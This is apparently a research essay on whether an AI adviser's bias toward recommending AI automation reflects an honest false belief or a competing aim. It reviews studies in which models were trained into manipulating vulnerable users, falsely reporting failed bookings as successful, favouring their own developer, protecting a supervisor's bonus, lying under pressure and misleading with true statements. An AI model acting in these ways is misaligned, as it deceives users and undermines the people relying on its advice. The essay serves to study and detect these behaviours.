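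The argument is weak where a developer deliberately trains a model to promote delegation, because such training could produce something other than a false belief. The model might still be sincere, but the argument gives no reason to think so. There is also one less reason to expect an honest error, since nobody was trying to make the model accurate about automation.

The argument is weakest when the bias comes from an instruction. The models that recommended sponsored flights in Wu and colleagues' study could do so without believing that the expensive flight was better for the user, and it's hard to see why they would have believed that. Their advice came from an instruction to favour someone else, and need not have involved an honest error about what is good for the user.

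A system prompt can also contain false claims instead of orders. A software vendor might falsely write that its tool makes fewer mistakes than human claims handlers, and a model that believed this would repeat it in good faith. But beliefs that come from a prompt seem shallow. Slocum and colleagues wrote the most convincing prompts they could and found that models used the false claims in their work but often abandoned them when challenged. Their internal states also suggested that the models were treating the claims as false.

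Developers may be able to change this. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of invented facts. They stated each document's fact in a marked part of the prompt, so that the model would learn to treat anything there as something it already knew. On simple questions about facts left out of the training, the model answered as if the stated fact were true, without citing the prompt, 9% of the time before training and 86% of the time after training on 10,000 facts.

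The planted facts were less robust than those that came from training on documents about a single fact, especially when users pushed back. The model was also more likely to cite the prompt as its source for recent events, which it had no other information about, and the same might happen with a new product. Still, if the method works on larger models, a vendor could give an adviser a sincere false belief just by writing it in the system prompt. The sincerity argument would then cover some system-prompt biases, but still not an order to favour the vendor's tools.

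### The cost of allowing any false belief

Under this argument, the adviser's belief makes it intent-aligned, whatever that belief is. Suppose the adviser tells the manager to dismiss her whole department tonight and give its work to an untested system. It could be sincere if it believes the system never makes mistakes. The saboteur who gives his employer bad estimates could also be sincere if he believes firms grow stronger by recovering from bad plans. For any advice, however harmful, we can describe a belief that would make it an attempt to help. If describing such a belief were enough, no behaviour would ever count as evidence against an AI's motives, and the definition of intent alignment would exclude nothing. Kosoy made the same objection about beliefs about what the user wants, and it applies equally to beliefs about what automation will do.

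Interpretationism makes it easiest to say that models have beliefs, but it also makes this problem worse. Under this view, we infer beliefs and desires together from the same behaviour, so a strange belief with a good aim may predict the adviser's recommendations just as well as an accurate belief with a bad one. Anyone defending the adviser therefore needs evidence of the belief besides the advice that the belief is supposed to excuse. Linnainmaa and colleagues had that evidence because the financial advisers put their own savings into the funds they sold. The manager's adviser can't provide the same kind of evidence, because it has no savings and will never have to work in the department it recommends automating.

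## The argument that a predictable bias shows a fault of motivation

The manager's adviser can't prove its sincerity by investing in automation, but one can ask why it hasn't corrected its own bias. If an adviser wanted to be accurate and could predict the direction of its errors, it would adjust its estimates. If it leaves a predictable error in place, something other than a desire for accuracy seems to be shaping its advice, and that looks like a fault of motivation.

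### Errors an adviser could predict

Let $\theta$ again be what delegating a task is truly worth, and let $I$ be everything the adviser knows. To keep its squared error as small as possible, it needs an estimate $x$ that minimises

$$E[(\theta-x)^2\mid I] = \mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid I) + \left(E[\theta\mid I]-x\right)^2$$

The adviser can do nothing about the first term, which is its uncertainty about the task. The second term is zero only if $x$ is the value the adviser expects, $E[\theta\mid I]$. So if the adviser is also calibrated, meaning that the values it expects match what turns out to be true on average, its errors should average zero given what it knows:

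$$E[\theta-x\mid I]=0$$

Adviser B, which says 60 when the truth is 50, has no reason to change its answer until it learns about its bias. If the manager shows it a hundred of its past estimates, each 10 points too high, it should then say 50. If it keeps saying 60, either it can't use the correction or something other than accuracy determines its answer.

The argument depends on what the adviser itself can predict, not what a researcher can. Trabelsi and colleagues found that their 11 models overestimated salaries for AI jobs, but the models had no record of their own errors. Later models may learn about such findings from their training text. The argument also requires the adviser to accept the correction. If it sincerely believes that automation usually works, it may think the manager is mistaken, so showing it a record of its errors is a fairer test than telling it that it is biased.

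Economists use the same condition to test whether forecasters are rational. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) applied it to 108 professional forecasters of US output growth who had each answered a quarterly survey at least 20 times. Ninety of them predicted too little growth on average. The test rejected unbiased forecasting at the 5% level for 29 of the 108, when chance alone would produce about five rejections.

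Those 29 may still have been good at their jobs, because the condition assumes that guessing too high is exactly as bad as guessing too low. When Elliott and colleagues allowed one error to be worse than the other, the rejection rate fell to about 5%, as expected for rational forecasters. The forecasters apparently treated overestimating growth as somewhat worse than underestimating it. The researchers warn that their tests can easily miss irrationality in samples this small.

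An adviser could be biased toward delegation for the same reason. Suppose it assigns a loss of $\alpha$ to each point of underestimation and $1-\alpha$ to each point of overestimation. Its best estimate is the value that the truth falls below with probability $\alpha$. If its beliefs about the task are normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, it should say 60 when $\alpha$ is 0.84, which makes underestimating about five times as bad as overestimating. Such an adviser has accurate beliefs and uses them correctly, yet it overrates the task by 10 points on average.

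Elliott and colleagues showed that the standard tests can't distinguish a forecaster who uses information badly from one who gives the two errors unequal weight. That distinction is close to the one between a fault of competence and a fault of motivation, so detecting a predictable bias doesn't show which fault is present. Unequal weights also aren't always a fault. If the manager has said that she would rather try a project that fails than miss one that works, an adviser that leans toward yes may be serving her, though it should tell her about the lean. The same adviser isn't serving her if its weights reflect the developer's interest in sales.

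A forecaster who weighs errors in both directions equally can also have good reason to be biased. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) shows that this can happen when a forecast influences a decision that changes the outcome, and the forecaster is unsure how the decision-maker will react. Advice about automation may be such a case, because a manager who expects a project to succeed may put more money and staff into it.

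### When an adviser can't correct itself

The obvious objection is that failing to correct a bias may itself be incompetence. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed many experiments in which people became less biased when they had a reason to be accurate, such as having to justify their judgements to others. But in several others, incentives or instructions to be accurate left the bias in place. Kunda explained that wanting to be accurate helps only if people have a better way of reasoning, recognise that it is better and can use it when needed. In one case, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant information than others did.

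Language models have similar trouble. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes models deciding over three rounds whether to convict a defendant. Large models came fairly close to revising their beliefs as probability theory requires, but every model departed from the theory in predictable ways, even when told to follow it. *Martingale Score* (2025) cites research by Qiu and colleagues in which models failed to properly revise their beliefs about a user's preferences over several rounds of conversation. A model that can't learn from what a user tells it about her preferences may also be unable to learn from a list of its past errors.

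One reply is that adviser B only has to subtract 10 from 60, and a model that can review an insurer's accounts can do that. The reply works for B because its error is constant. A real adviser might learn only that models like it tend to overrate AI, which doesn't tell it how far to lower its estimate for one claims department. The vaguer the correction, the more plausible it is that the adviser doesn't know how to apply it.

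Inability should also affect corrections in both directions. Suppose the adviser raises its estimates when the manager shows it that they were too low, but doesn't lower them when the manager shows it that they were too high. It can clearly use a correction, so inability is a poor explanation. This still doesn't prove a fault of motivation. An adviser that sincerely but wrongly believes automation works will find evidence for it more believable than evidence against it, and that may be reasonable given its belief.

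Even if one rules out both inability and disbelief, the argument shows only that something other than a concern for accuracy contributes to the bias. That could be an aim of getting work handed to AI, but it could also be a habit, an instruction or a wish to please the manager.

### Motivated reasoning

In motivated reasoning, a person selects and weighs considerations to reach a conclusion they already favour. Kunda defined motivation as any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of reasoning, and distinguished two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right conclusion, whatever it is, and use the methods that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use the methods that seem most likely to produce the particular conclusion they want.

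Kunda proposed that people with directional goals try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. For example, people who want to believe they will do well academically may recall more of their past successes than their failures. They don't notice that their recall is selective, so they feel objective and sincerely believe the result.

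This is a problem for the sincerity argument, according to which it doesn't matter where a false belief came from. The doctor who has read only a drug company's favourable trials would presumably change her mind if someone showed her the others, whereas a motivated reasoner would look for faults in them. The motivated reasoner's belief is sincere, but the wish that produced it still affects how they handle new evidence. More evidence might not much improve the advice of an adviser like this, and better reasoning skills might only help it find better excuses.

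Such an adviser is hard to recognise. In the 1970s, critics of research on motivated reasoning pointed out that every supposed example could be explained by people's existing beliefs, which might have made the flattering conclusion seem more plausible. The same problem arises with AI. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of two analysts who read the same reports of election irregularities. One honestly updates a strong prior belief while the other looks for support for a favoured outcome, and they may reach the same conclusion. Telling them apart requires examining the steps of their analysis.

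Training can produce something that looks like motivated reasoning in a language model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the model about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. The researchers made some of these users gullible or overdependent on the model, and those users gave better ratings when it encouraged them to give in. The model learned to encourage the vulnerable users and give the rest sound advice, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

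The researchers then had a model from this setting write out its reasoning before answering, which it had not done in training. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the facts of the case, and almost never reasoned its way to better advice. Williams and colleagues called this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that such reasoning became more common as training continued.

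A false belief that drugs are harmless can't explain this behaviour, since the same model gave other users sound advice. But the model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show its motives. Williams and colleagues point out that such reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches an answer, and they draw no firm conclusion about intent. Taken literally, the reasoning would mostly support the innocent view, because it repeatedly described the model as acting for the user's benefit.

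### A preference that follows an assigned identity

One way to look for a motive is to change whose interests are at stake while keeping the facts the same. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) did this by changing which system a language model identified itself as. This was possible because GPT-4o didn't reliably identify itself when used through OpenAI's API. It also showed no clear preference between GPT and its rivals there, although it had strongly favoured GPT on the public website.

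The researchers added a single line telling the model that it was ChatGPT, or that it was a competitor. They then gave it the names of two AI companies and a list of good and bad words, and asked it to write one of the names after each word. The table shows the share of words that it matched in its real developer's favour, where 50% is neutral:

| Model and comparison | With its true identity | With the competitor's identity |
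|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Anthropic | 91% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over OpenAI | 85% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over Anthropic | 74% | 13% |

All four preferences reversed, though the reversal was slight when Gemini compared Google with OpenAI. A fixed false belief about the merits of OpenAI can't explain the reversals, since the added line gave the model no new information about OpenAI. The effect also appeared when the researchers told models that they were Kingo, an invented model. The models then favoured Kingo's developer, which was also invented.

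The preference also appeared in tasks closer to giving advice. In one test, GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot for a hospital on a seven-point scale. When assigned the identity of ChatGPT, it gave the chatbot 4.77 if GPT powered it and 4.61 if Gemini did. When assigned the identity of Gemini, it gave 4.57 for GPT and 5.12 for Gemini. In 20 of 24 comparisons involving chatbots, security software and job candidates, the model gave a significantly higher rating to the option connected with its assigned identity. The differences were usually less than a quarter of a point, but the ratings varied so little that the favoured option scored higher about 66% of the time. When the researchers repeated half of these experiments with an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, the figure was still about 65%.

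The researchers argue that this result rules out role-playing, because a model playing the part of an unbiased judge should have become less biased. That seems too strong, since a model imitating an OpenAI product might continue to favour OpenAI after promising to be fair, as a loyal employee might. However, models also matched words like "me" with good words when the researchers had given them no identity, which is harder to explain as role-playing.

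The bias could have other innocent explanations. Much text describes AI assistants as helpful, so telling a model that it is a particular assistant may link that assistant's name with praise. A model with some reason to think it is competent could also infer that whichever model it turns out to be is competent. That would be a sensible reason to rate its own chatbot a little higher, but not to match its developer's name with "love" or "peace". Lehr and colleagues describe the bias as an association between "self" and "good", and say it doesn't imply that the models have agency. Such an association can shift a model's ratings even if the model isn't trying to promote itself.

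These experiments also don't show a bias toward delegation, because they mostly compare one AI company with another, not AI with the manager's staff. Bo and colleagues (2024) found that models trusted an "LLM agent" less than a plain algorithm, which suggests that self-preference doesn't automatically extend to other AI systems.

### Advice that protects an executive's bonus

So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, changed the person a model reported to rather than the model's identity. Eight models advised a fictional company on whether to fund a research programme or a marketing campaign. Cutting either would raise operating income immediately but reduce later returns. The models also saw a document about the chief executive's pay, which included a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million.

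In half of the 5,757 trials, the company was on course to beat the target by $40,000, so the bonus was safe. In the other half, it was on course to fall $30,000 short, and a large enough cut would save the bonus. Two sentences in the system prompt specified whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Every version of the prompt instructed the model to make objective recommendations and consider long-term value.

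When the bonus was at stake, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting the investment by an extra 8.1% of its budget. Those reporting to the board recommended an extra 3.5%, and those reporting to the auditor an extra 4.3%. The fairest estimate of loyalty to the chief executive is the difference from the auditor's figure:

$$8.1-4.3=3.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

That difference could be chance (p = .065, even on a one-sided test). A follow-up with four models gives better evidence. The model always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus belonged either to the chief executive or to another executive. The response to the shortfall was 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the chief executive and 4.2 when it belonged to the other executive. The main experiment also included an equipment purchase that didn't affect operating income, and the bonus made no detectable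 difference for that purchase. So at least some models seem to respond to their supervisor's personal interest. Five of the eight had a significant response when they reported to the chief executive, while o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not.

Many of the written recommendations included calculations of how a cut would secure the bonus and presented this as an ordinary business reason, without calling it a conflict of interest. In one trial, the model wrote in its reasoning that the bonus shouldn't be the main consideration, but then recommended ending the programme in its message to the chief executive without mentioning the bonus. So and Imas say that such an omission doesn't prove concealment, since the message was much shorter than the reasoning, and that their definitions aren't claims about intent.

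A shortfall can be a legitimate reason to cut spending, which may explain part of the response even among models reporting to the auditor. The instruction to report to the chief executive may also have led models to treat him as their principal. If so, they were trying to do what their principal wanted, but were wrong about who their principal was or what he wanted from them. Their mistake would still harm the company, but they would not have an aim of their own.

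The models' response to correction also counts against a persistent motive. When So and Imas told four models that the bonus was a conflict and must not influence the recommendation, the effect of the shortfall fell from 9.7 to 1.9 points. Telling the models to be objective hadn't prevented the bias, but this more specific instruction reduced it, so perhaps they had failed to recognise that the bonus was a problem. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers collected some of the data months apart.

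In another follow-up, models were told exactly how much future value a cut would destroy. Putting the bonus at stake still raised the cuts recommended by models reporting to the chief executive by 7.8 points relative to those reporting to the auditor. But nearly all of that gap arose because models reporting to the auditor recommended cuts 6.9 points smaller when the bonus was at stake, while those reporting to the chief executive recommended cuts only 0.9 points larger. This is weak evidence that models will sacrifice a company's future for their supervisor's pay, especially since the gap falls to 4.2 points if one includes a model that the researchers excluded for its unusual results.

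### Indifference to truth

An adviser with no false belief and no aim of promoting delegation may still not care whether what it says is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of speech bullshit. A bullshitter says whatever suits the occasion, which may happen to be true, and unlike a liar does not have to keep track of the truth to avoid it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, looked for this in language models. They compare a model's belief $p$, the probability it gives to a statement in a multiple-choice question, with its claim $y$, which is 1 if it tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. Their Bullshit Index is

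$$\text{BI} = 1-|r(p,y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between beliefs and claims over many statements. The index is near 0 if the claims follow the beliefs closely and near 1 if the two are unrelated. A consistent liar also scores near 0, because its claims depend on its beliefs in reverse.

The researchers tested small Llama models before and after training them to satisfy users. Each model acted as a shopping assistant and helped a customer who wanted a particular feature, such as a high screen resolution. The model could see the product's details, but the customer could see only the price. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that a product had the feature:

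| What the product details showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model stopped being committed to reporting the truth more than it became confused about it. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o left open whether ratings had changed what the model believed or only what it said. In Liang and colleagues' study, the change was mainly in what the model said. But the facts were in the prompt, and training might have more effect on a model's belief about something less definite, such as how often automation succeeds.

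Training also made the model more likely to mislead with true statements, which Liang and colleagues call paltering. An adviser would be paltering if it described three successful automation projects and left out the failures, and it could still pass a check of every individual claim. In the shopping tests, paltering became 57.8% more frequent after training and did nearly twice as much damage to customers' choices.

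The index measures how closely claims follow beliefs, so it can fail to detect a bias. If a model's beliefs are all 10 points too high but it reports them faithfully, its index doesn't change. Liang and colleagues intend this, since such a model is making an honest mistake. But the index also barely responds when a model is too ready to say yes. Suppose a model gives ten projects chances of success of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. If it predicts success whenever the chance is above 50%, its index is 0.13. If it does so whenever the chance is above 30%, it predicts success for two projects it expects to fail, but its index rises only to 0.20. If it predicts success for all ten, the index is undefined, because there are no negative claims to compare.

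Indifference to truth is hard to classify as a fault of either motivation or competence. An indifferent adviser might recommend delegation only because training rewarded enthusiastic answers, without trying to get anything delegated. But the manager wants to know what would be best for her firm, and an adviser that doesn't mind whether its answer is true isn't trying to tell her. Teaching it more about automation wouldn't help much if its beliefs have little influence on its advice. That is a good reason to call its indifference a fault of motivation, even though it has no competing aim. The exception is an adviser that mistakenly thinks she wants encouragement more than information. It is trying to give her what she wants, and its careless claims come from an honest error about her.

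### From a selected bias to an aim

Suppose the developer's records show that training rewarded the adviser's bias. One might then argue that the adviser has the bias because it earned reward, and so must be aiming at it. Christiano's comparison with evolution is a warning against this inference, though the inference is more plausible in some cases than in others.

It matters exactly what training rewarded. If users gave better ratings to enthusiastic answers about automation, training selected for pleasing users, and the bias toward delegation was a side effect. Even if the adviser aimed at what training rewarded, it would be aiming at approval, so it would stop recommending automation to managers who disliked the idea.

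Suppose instead that the developer rewarded every recommendation to delegate. A model could earn that reward through a false belief or a habit just as well as through an aim. Similarly, a firm that kept whichever financial advisers sold the most expensive funds would be selecting for sales, but it could end up with advisers who sincerely believed in the funds and didn't care about sales. What training selected for explains why the bias exists, but not how the model produces it.

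The inference from what training selected for to what a model aims at is stronger when no simple belief or habit could have earned the reward. The model that Williams and colleagues trained had to treat vulnerable users differently from others, so neither a general belief about drugs nor a habit of encouraging everyone would have worked. But a fairly simple rule would have, such as encouraging anyone who seems dependent on the chatbot. A model could follow that rule without representing approval as a goal or working out how to get it.

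Another of their experiments looks more like the pursuit of a goal. A booking assistant learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, because users rated it badly when it admitted the error. In another version of the training, which filtered harmful conversations out of the data, the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead of lying about it. Someone who wanted good ratings and couldn't lie might do the same. However, each tactic came from its own version of the training, so the experiment shows only that training can produce a second tactic for earning reward when a filter blocks the first. It doesn't show that a finished model would look for one.

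Before attributing an aim to the adviser, we would want to see it change its tactics without further training. If its enthusiasm were putting the manager off automation, an adviser that was trying to get the work delegated would have a reason to sound more doubtful, whereas one that had only learned to sound enthusiastic would continue to do so.

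## Tests for telling a false belief from a competing aim

An adviser's recommendations, no matter how many are collected, can't show whether it has a false belief about delegation or an aim of its own. Telling the two apart requires other evidence about what the adviser believes, how it responds to correction, and what it does when the belief and the aim would lead to different advice.

### Two advisers who always agree

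Let $v$ be what delegating a task is truly worth to the claims manager, and suppose she should delegate whenever that is more than some threshold $t$. A mistaken adviser cares only about her benefit but believes that delegation is worth $v+10$. A partisan adviser correctly believes that it is worth $v$, but gives delegation a bonus of 10 points because it wants work handed to AI. Each recommends delegation under this condition:

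$$\text{mistaken: } \underbrace{(v+10)}_{\text{believed benefit}} > t \qquad\qquad \text{partisan: } \underbrace{v}_{\text{believed benefit}} + \underbrace{10}_{\text{bonus}} > t$$

The two conditions are the same, so the advisers agree about every task at every threshold. If the true worth is 50 and the threshold is 55, both wrongly recommend delegation. More generally, an adviser that overrates delegation by $b$ points and gives it a bonus of $k$ points recommends it when $v+b+k>t$, so its recommendations reveal only the sum of $b$ and $k$. An adviser that overrates delegation by 25 points but takes 15 off because it dislikes delegating would also give the same advice.

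The manager could ask each adviser for its estimate instead of a recommendation. The mistaken adviser would say 60. The partisan adviser would reveal its competing aim if it said 50, but it wants her to delegate, so it has a reason to say 60 too.

### Why any behaviour fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this. They asked whether inverse reinforcement learning, the method in Kosoy's example, can work when people are often irrational. They described a person as having two parts: a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function together are a possible explanation of someone's behaviour $\pi$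 if

$$p(R)=\pi$$

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any goal. Watching for longer wouldn't help, since the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

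In these terms, the mistaken adviser's reward function contains only the manager's benefit, but the planner overrates delegation. The partisan adviser has an accurate planner and a reward function that includes the bonus.

One might hope to settle the matter by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program that has the planner and the reward function needs only a short extra step to compute the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But one can also get from the behaviour to some absurd explanations in a short step, so these are about as simple as an explanation can be:

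- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does at each moment, and does it.
- The agent wants to avoid exactly what it does at each moment, and its planner always picks the worst option.

A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is, which the behaviour doesn't determine. Armstrong and Mindermann argued for this claim but didn't prove it. They did show that reversing both the planner and the reward function gives an explanation about as simple as the original, so simplicity can't distinguish an adviser that wants to help from one that wants to do harm but consistently fails. The results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

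Simplicity doesn't distinguish the mistaken adviser from the partisan one either. Each is an accurate and helpful adviser with a single 10 added, to a belief for the mistaken adviser and to a reward for the partisan one.

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs some assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and can't get these from observation alone. People evidently share such assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives. Linnainmaa and colleagues, for example, assumed in their study of financial advisers that people want good returns on their own savings.

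Such an assumption is harder to find for a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually guess that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, but we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of a language model. The paper adds that acting and communicating are not clearly distinct for a model in conversation, so we can't easily check what it says against what it does.

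An adviser's answers to a test are part of its behaviour, so the theorem applies to them too. A test can distinguish the two advisers only if we assume something more, for example that the adviser isn't faking its answers.

### The same dispute in psychology

Psychologists had a similar dispute over why people tend to take credit for their successes and blame their failures on something else. People may do this because they want to think well of themselves, or simply because they expect to succeed, so a failure seems to need an outside explanation. Tetlock and Levi (1982), in *Attribution Bias*, judged the debate inconclusive because theorists could explain any experiment either way. Kruglanski, in *Motivation and social cognition*, remarked that Tetlock and Levi had argued that neither side could ever win the debate, while Kunda had concluded that one side had won.

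Tetlock and Levi also suggested modeling precisely how people arrive at an explanation instead of setting the two accounts against each other. Anderson and Slusher (1986) took up this suggestion with a model in which motivation influences which knowledge people draw on to choose an explanation. Kunda likewise thought the dispute had lasted partly because researchers had neglected the mechanisms of motivated reasoning.

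The same advice applies to AI advisers, which are in some ways easier to study than people. Researchers can repeat a question to the same model with one detail changed, and they can look at its internal states.

### Whether the adviser could have done better

An early attempt at a test came from OpenAI's work on Codex, a model trained to write computer code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) cites Christiano's definition of intent alignment but notes that it is unclear how far such a model has intentions. The paper therefore proposes a criterion that researchers can check by experiment. A model is intent-misaligned if it gives output B where the user would prefer output A, and it is capable of both

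1. giving A instead, and
2. telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

"Capable" includes abilities that the model has but doesn't normally show. If a better prompt or a little further training that adds no new ability gets the model to do something, the model was already capable of it.

The researchers wrote a subtly faulty solution to each of 30 programming problems, using slips that programmers often make, such as counting one step too many. They then gave Codex 158 problems, each preceded by three correct examples, three subtly buggy ones or none. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

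Codex could write better code, since it did so when given good examples. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that a little training would enable it to recognise an instruction to write correct code. They concluded that Codex was misaligned and seemed to be "trying" to continue the text in the same style rather than help the user. They acknowledged that the buggy examples might instead have confused the model too much for it to write good code, but thought this unlikely because its training data contained plenty of poor code.

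The criterion is too harsh on honest errors when applied to advice. The mistaken adviser overrates every task by 10 points, so telling it to subtract 10 would make its advice correct. If that counts as revealing an ability it already had, both the mistaken and the partisan adviser are misaligned. The instruction may instead have given the mistaken adviser a fact it didn't know, in which case it lacked the ability before. The paper gives no clear rule for deciding whether a prompt reveals an ability or supplies one.

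A fairer version of the test would use only prompts that contain no information about automation. For example, the manager could tell the adviser to disregard any preference it may have about who does the work. The mistaken adviser has no such preference, so it would still say 60, but a partisan adviser that obeyed would say 50. If the estimate falls, the adviser already knew enough to give better advice.

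If the estimate falls after the instruction, that would count against the false-belief explanation, but it wouldn't prove a competing aim. The instruction might also interrupt a habit or, as may have happened in So and Imas's study, alert the adviser to a conflict of interest it hadn't noticed. If the estimate doesn't fall, the adviser may really believe it, or may be partisan and have ignored the instruction.

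### Measuring what a model believes

Another approach is to find out what the adviser believes by questioning it when it has no reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this for factual questions. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives when it is not under pressure to lie, provided that this answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. A model is inaccurate if its belief is false, and it lies if it says something that contradicts its belief in order to make someone else believe that statement.

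Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a statement such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%". The researchers first give the model a reason to state a falsehood, for example by asking for a press statement that would read better with one. In separate conversations, they ask it neutrally about the same fact three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers don't agree, the researchers record that the model has no belief and don't count anything it said as a lie. A second model extracts the claim from each answer so a program can compare them.

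Of ten prominent models, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of the examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest. To check the benchmark's classifications, the researchers removed the pressure after each of GPT-4o's answers and asked it whether it had lied. Its replies matched the classifications in 83.6% of the clear cases.

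Some later models do much better. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, gives honesty scores from about 42% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95% when it reasons before answering, while the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scores 45%. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and about 45% for Code World Model. It also reports that scores fall when one ignores the written reasoning and judges only the final answer, which may be all that a user sees. One researcher tested seven recent models for *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*. Most still fitted the pattern of more computing power going with less honesty, but two were far more honest than it predicts.

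The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, so it also counts examples in which the model evades the question or has no stable belief. Scale Labs says that these make up about 25% to 35% of each model's examples. A model that lies in 5% of examples and evades or has no belief in 30% would score 95%, although it told the truth in only 65%.

A developer can also train against the behaviour the test measures. The Decoder reported that the deception rate on MASK rose from 43% for xAI's Grok 4 to 46% and 49% for the two versions of Grok 4.1. For a later model, the *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) says that xAI penalises deception and other harmful tendencies during training and tests honesty with a modified version of MASK. A model trained this way might become more honest, or it might only learn to recognise tests of honesty.

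Honesty on MASK may not carry over to other situations. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran the benchmark on 12 models that had also played a game in which an impostor has to deceive the other players, and found no statistically significant link between a model's honesty score and its success as the impostor. Twelve models are too few to rule out a link, and a model might reasonably treat deceiving other players in a game differently from lying to a user.

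The ideal result for the manager would be to catch the adviser contradicting itself. Suppose it tells her that automation projects usually succeed, but tells a student who asks for the success rate that half of them fail. Then its advice to her can't rest on a false belief about the success rate. A mistaken adviser would give the manager and the student the same high figure, which would count as honest but inaccurate under MASK.

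The partisan adviser could still pass this test. Ren and colleagues remove the pressure to lie by changing the prompt, which works if the pressure came from the prompt. If training gave the adviser an aim of its own, it would still have that aim when the student asked, and it might give the student the high figure too. MASK also covers only explicit falsehoods about verifiable facts, so an adviser that misleads by omission would pass. Nor can MASK check an estimate of what delegation is worth to one insurance firm, because there is no known correct answer to compare it with.

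Even a clear contradiction doesn't reveal the motive. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into their scenarios and didn't check for it separately, so a model that was obeying an instruction or playing a part would also count as lying.

Researchers can also look for a model's beliefs with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. Such a probe could help with a partisan adviser that gives everyone the same account, because the probe doesn't depend on what the adviser chooses to say. But testing the probe requires labelled examples of knowing falsehoods, and the paper concedes that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something.

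A probe may also detect something other than what its makers intended. *Position* (2026) describes stress tests in which a model says false things harmlessly, for example because the user asked for sarcasm. If a probe for deceptive intent also responds to these, it may be detecting falsehood rather than intent. *Position* recommends that anyone proposing a mechanism also name a competing explanation they tried to rule out. For the adviser, one such explanation would be that the probe responds to sales language.

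### Measuring what a model prefers

One can also try to measure a competing aim directly. To find out why some models lie more than others, Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes, some honest, such as returning a lost wallet with its cash, and others dishonest, such as hiding a product defect to close a deal. They used these choices to calculate how much each model valued honesty, and found that models that valued it more lied less.

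The same method could measure how much an adviser values delegation. Researchers would describe two outcomes that are equally good for the firm, with the same costs, errors and customer complaints. Staff do the work in one, and an AI system does it in the other. The mistaken adviser should be indifferent, because it cares only about results and these are the same, while the partisan adviser should prefer the AI. The researchers could then measure the bonus it gives to delegation by making the AI outcome gradually worse until the adviser no longer preferred it.

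The result would be misleading if the adviser assumed advantages that the description left out, for example that the AI system would keep improving. A model's stated preferences may also differ from its choices, as they did when Bo and colleagues compared models' trust ratings with their bets. And an adviser could hide its preference by claiming to be indifferent.

### Whether the adviser responds to correction

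A record of past errors should bring the mistaken adviser's belief down toward 50. The partisan adviser already believes 50, so the record changes neither its belief nor its bonus. If an adviser has both faults, say an overestimate of 6 points and a bonus of 4, fully correcting its belief would still leave a bias of 4 points.

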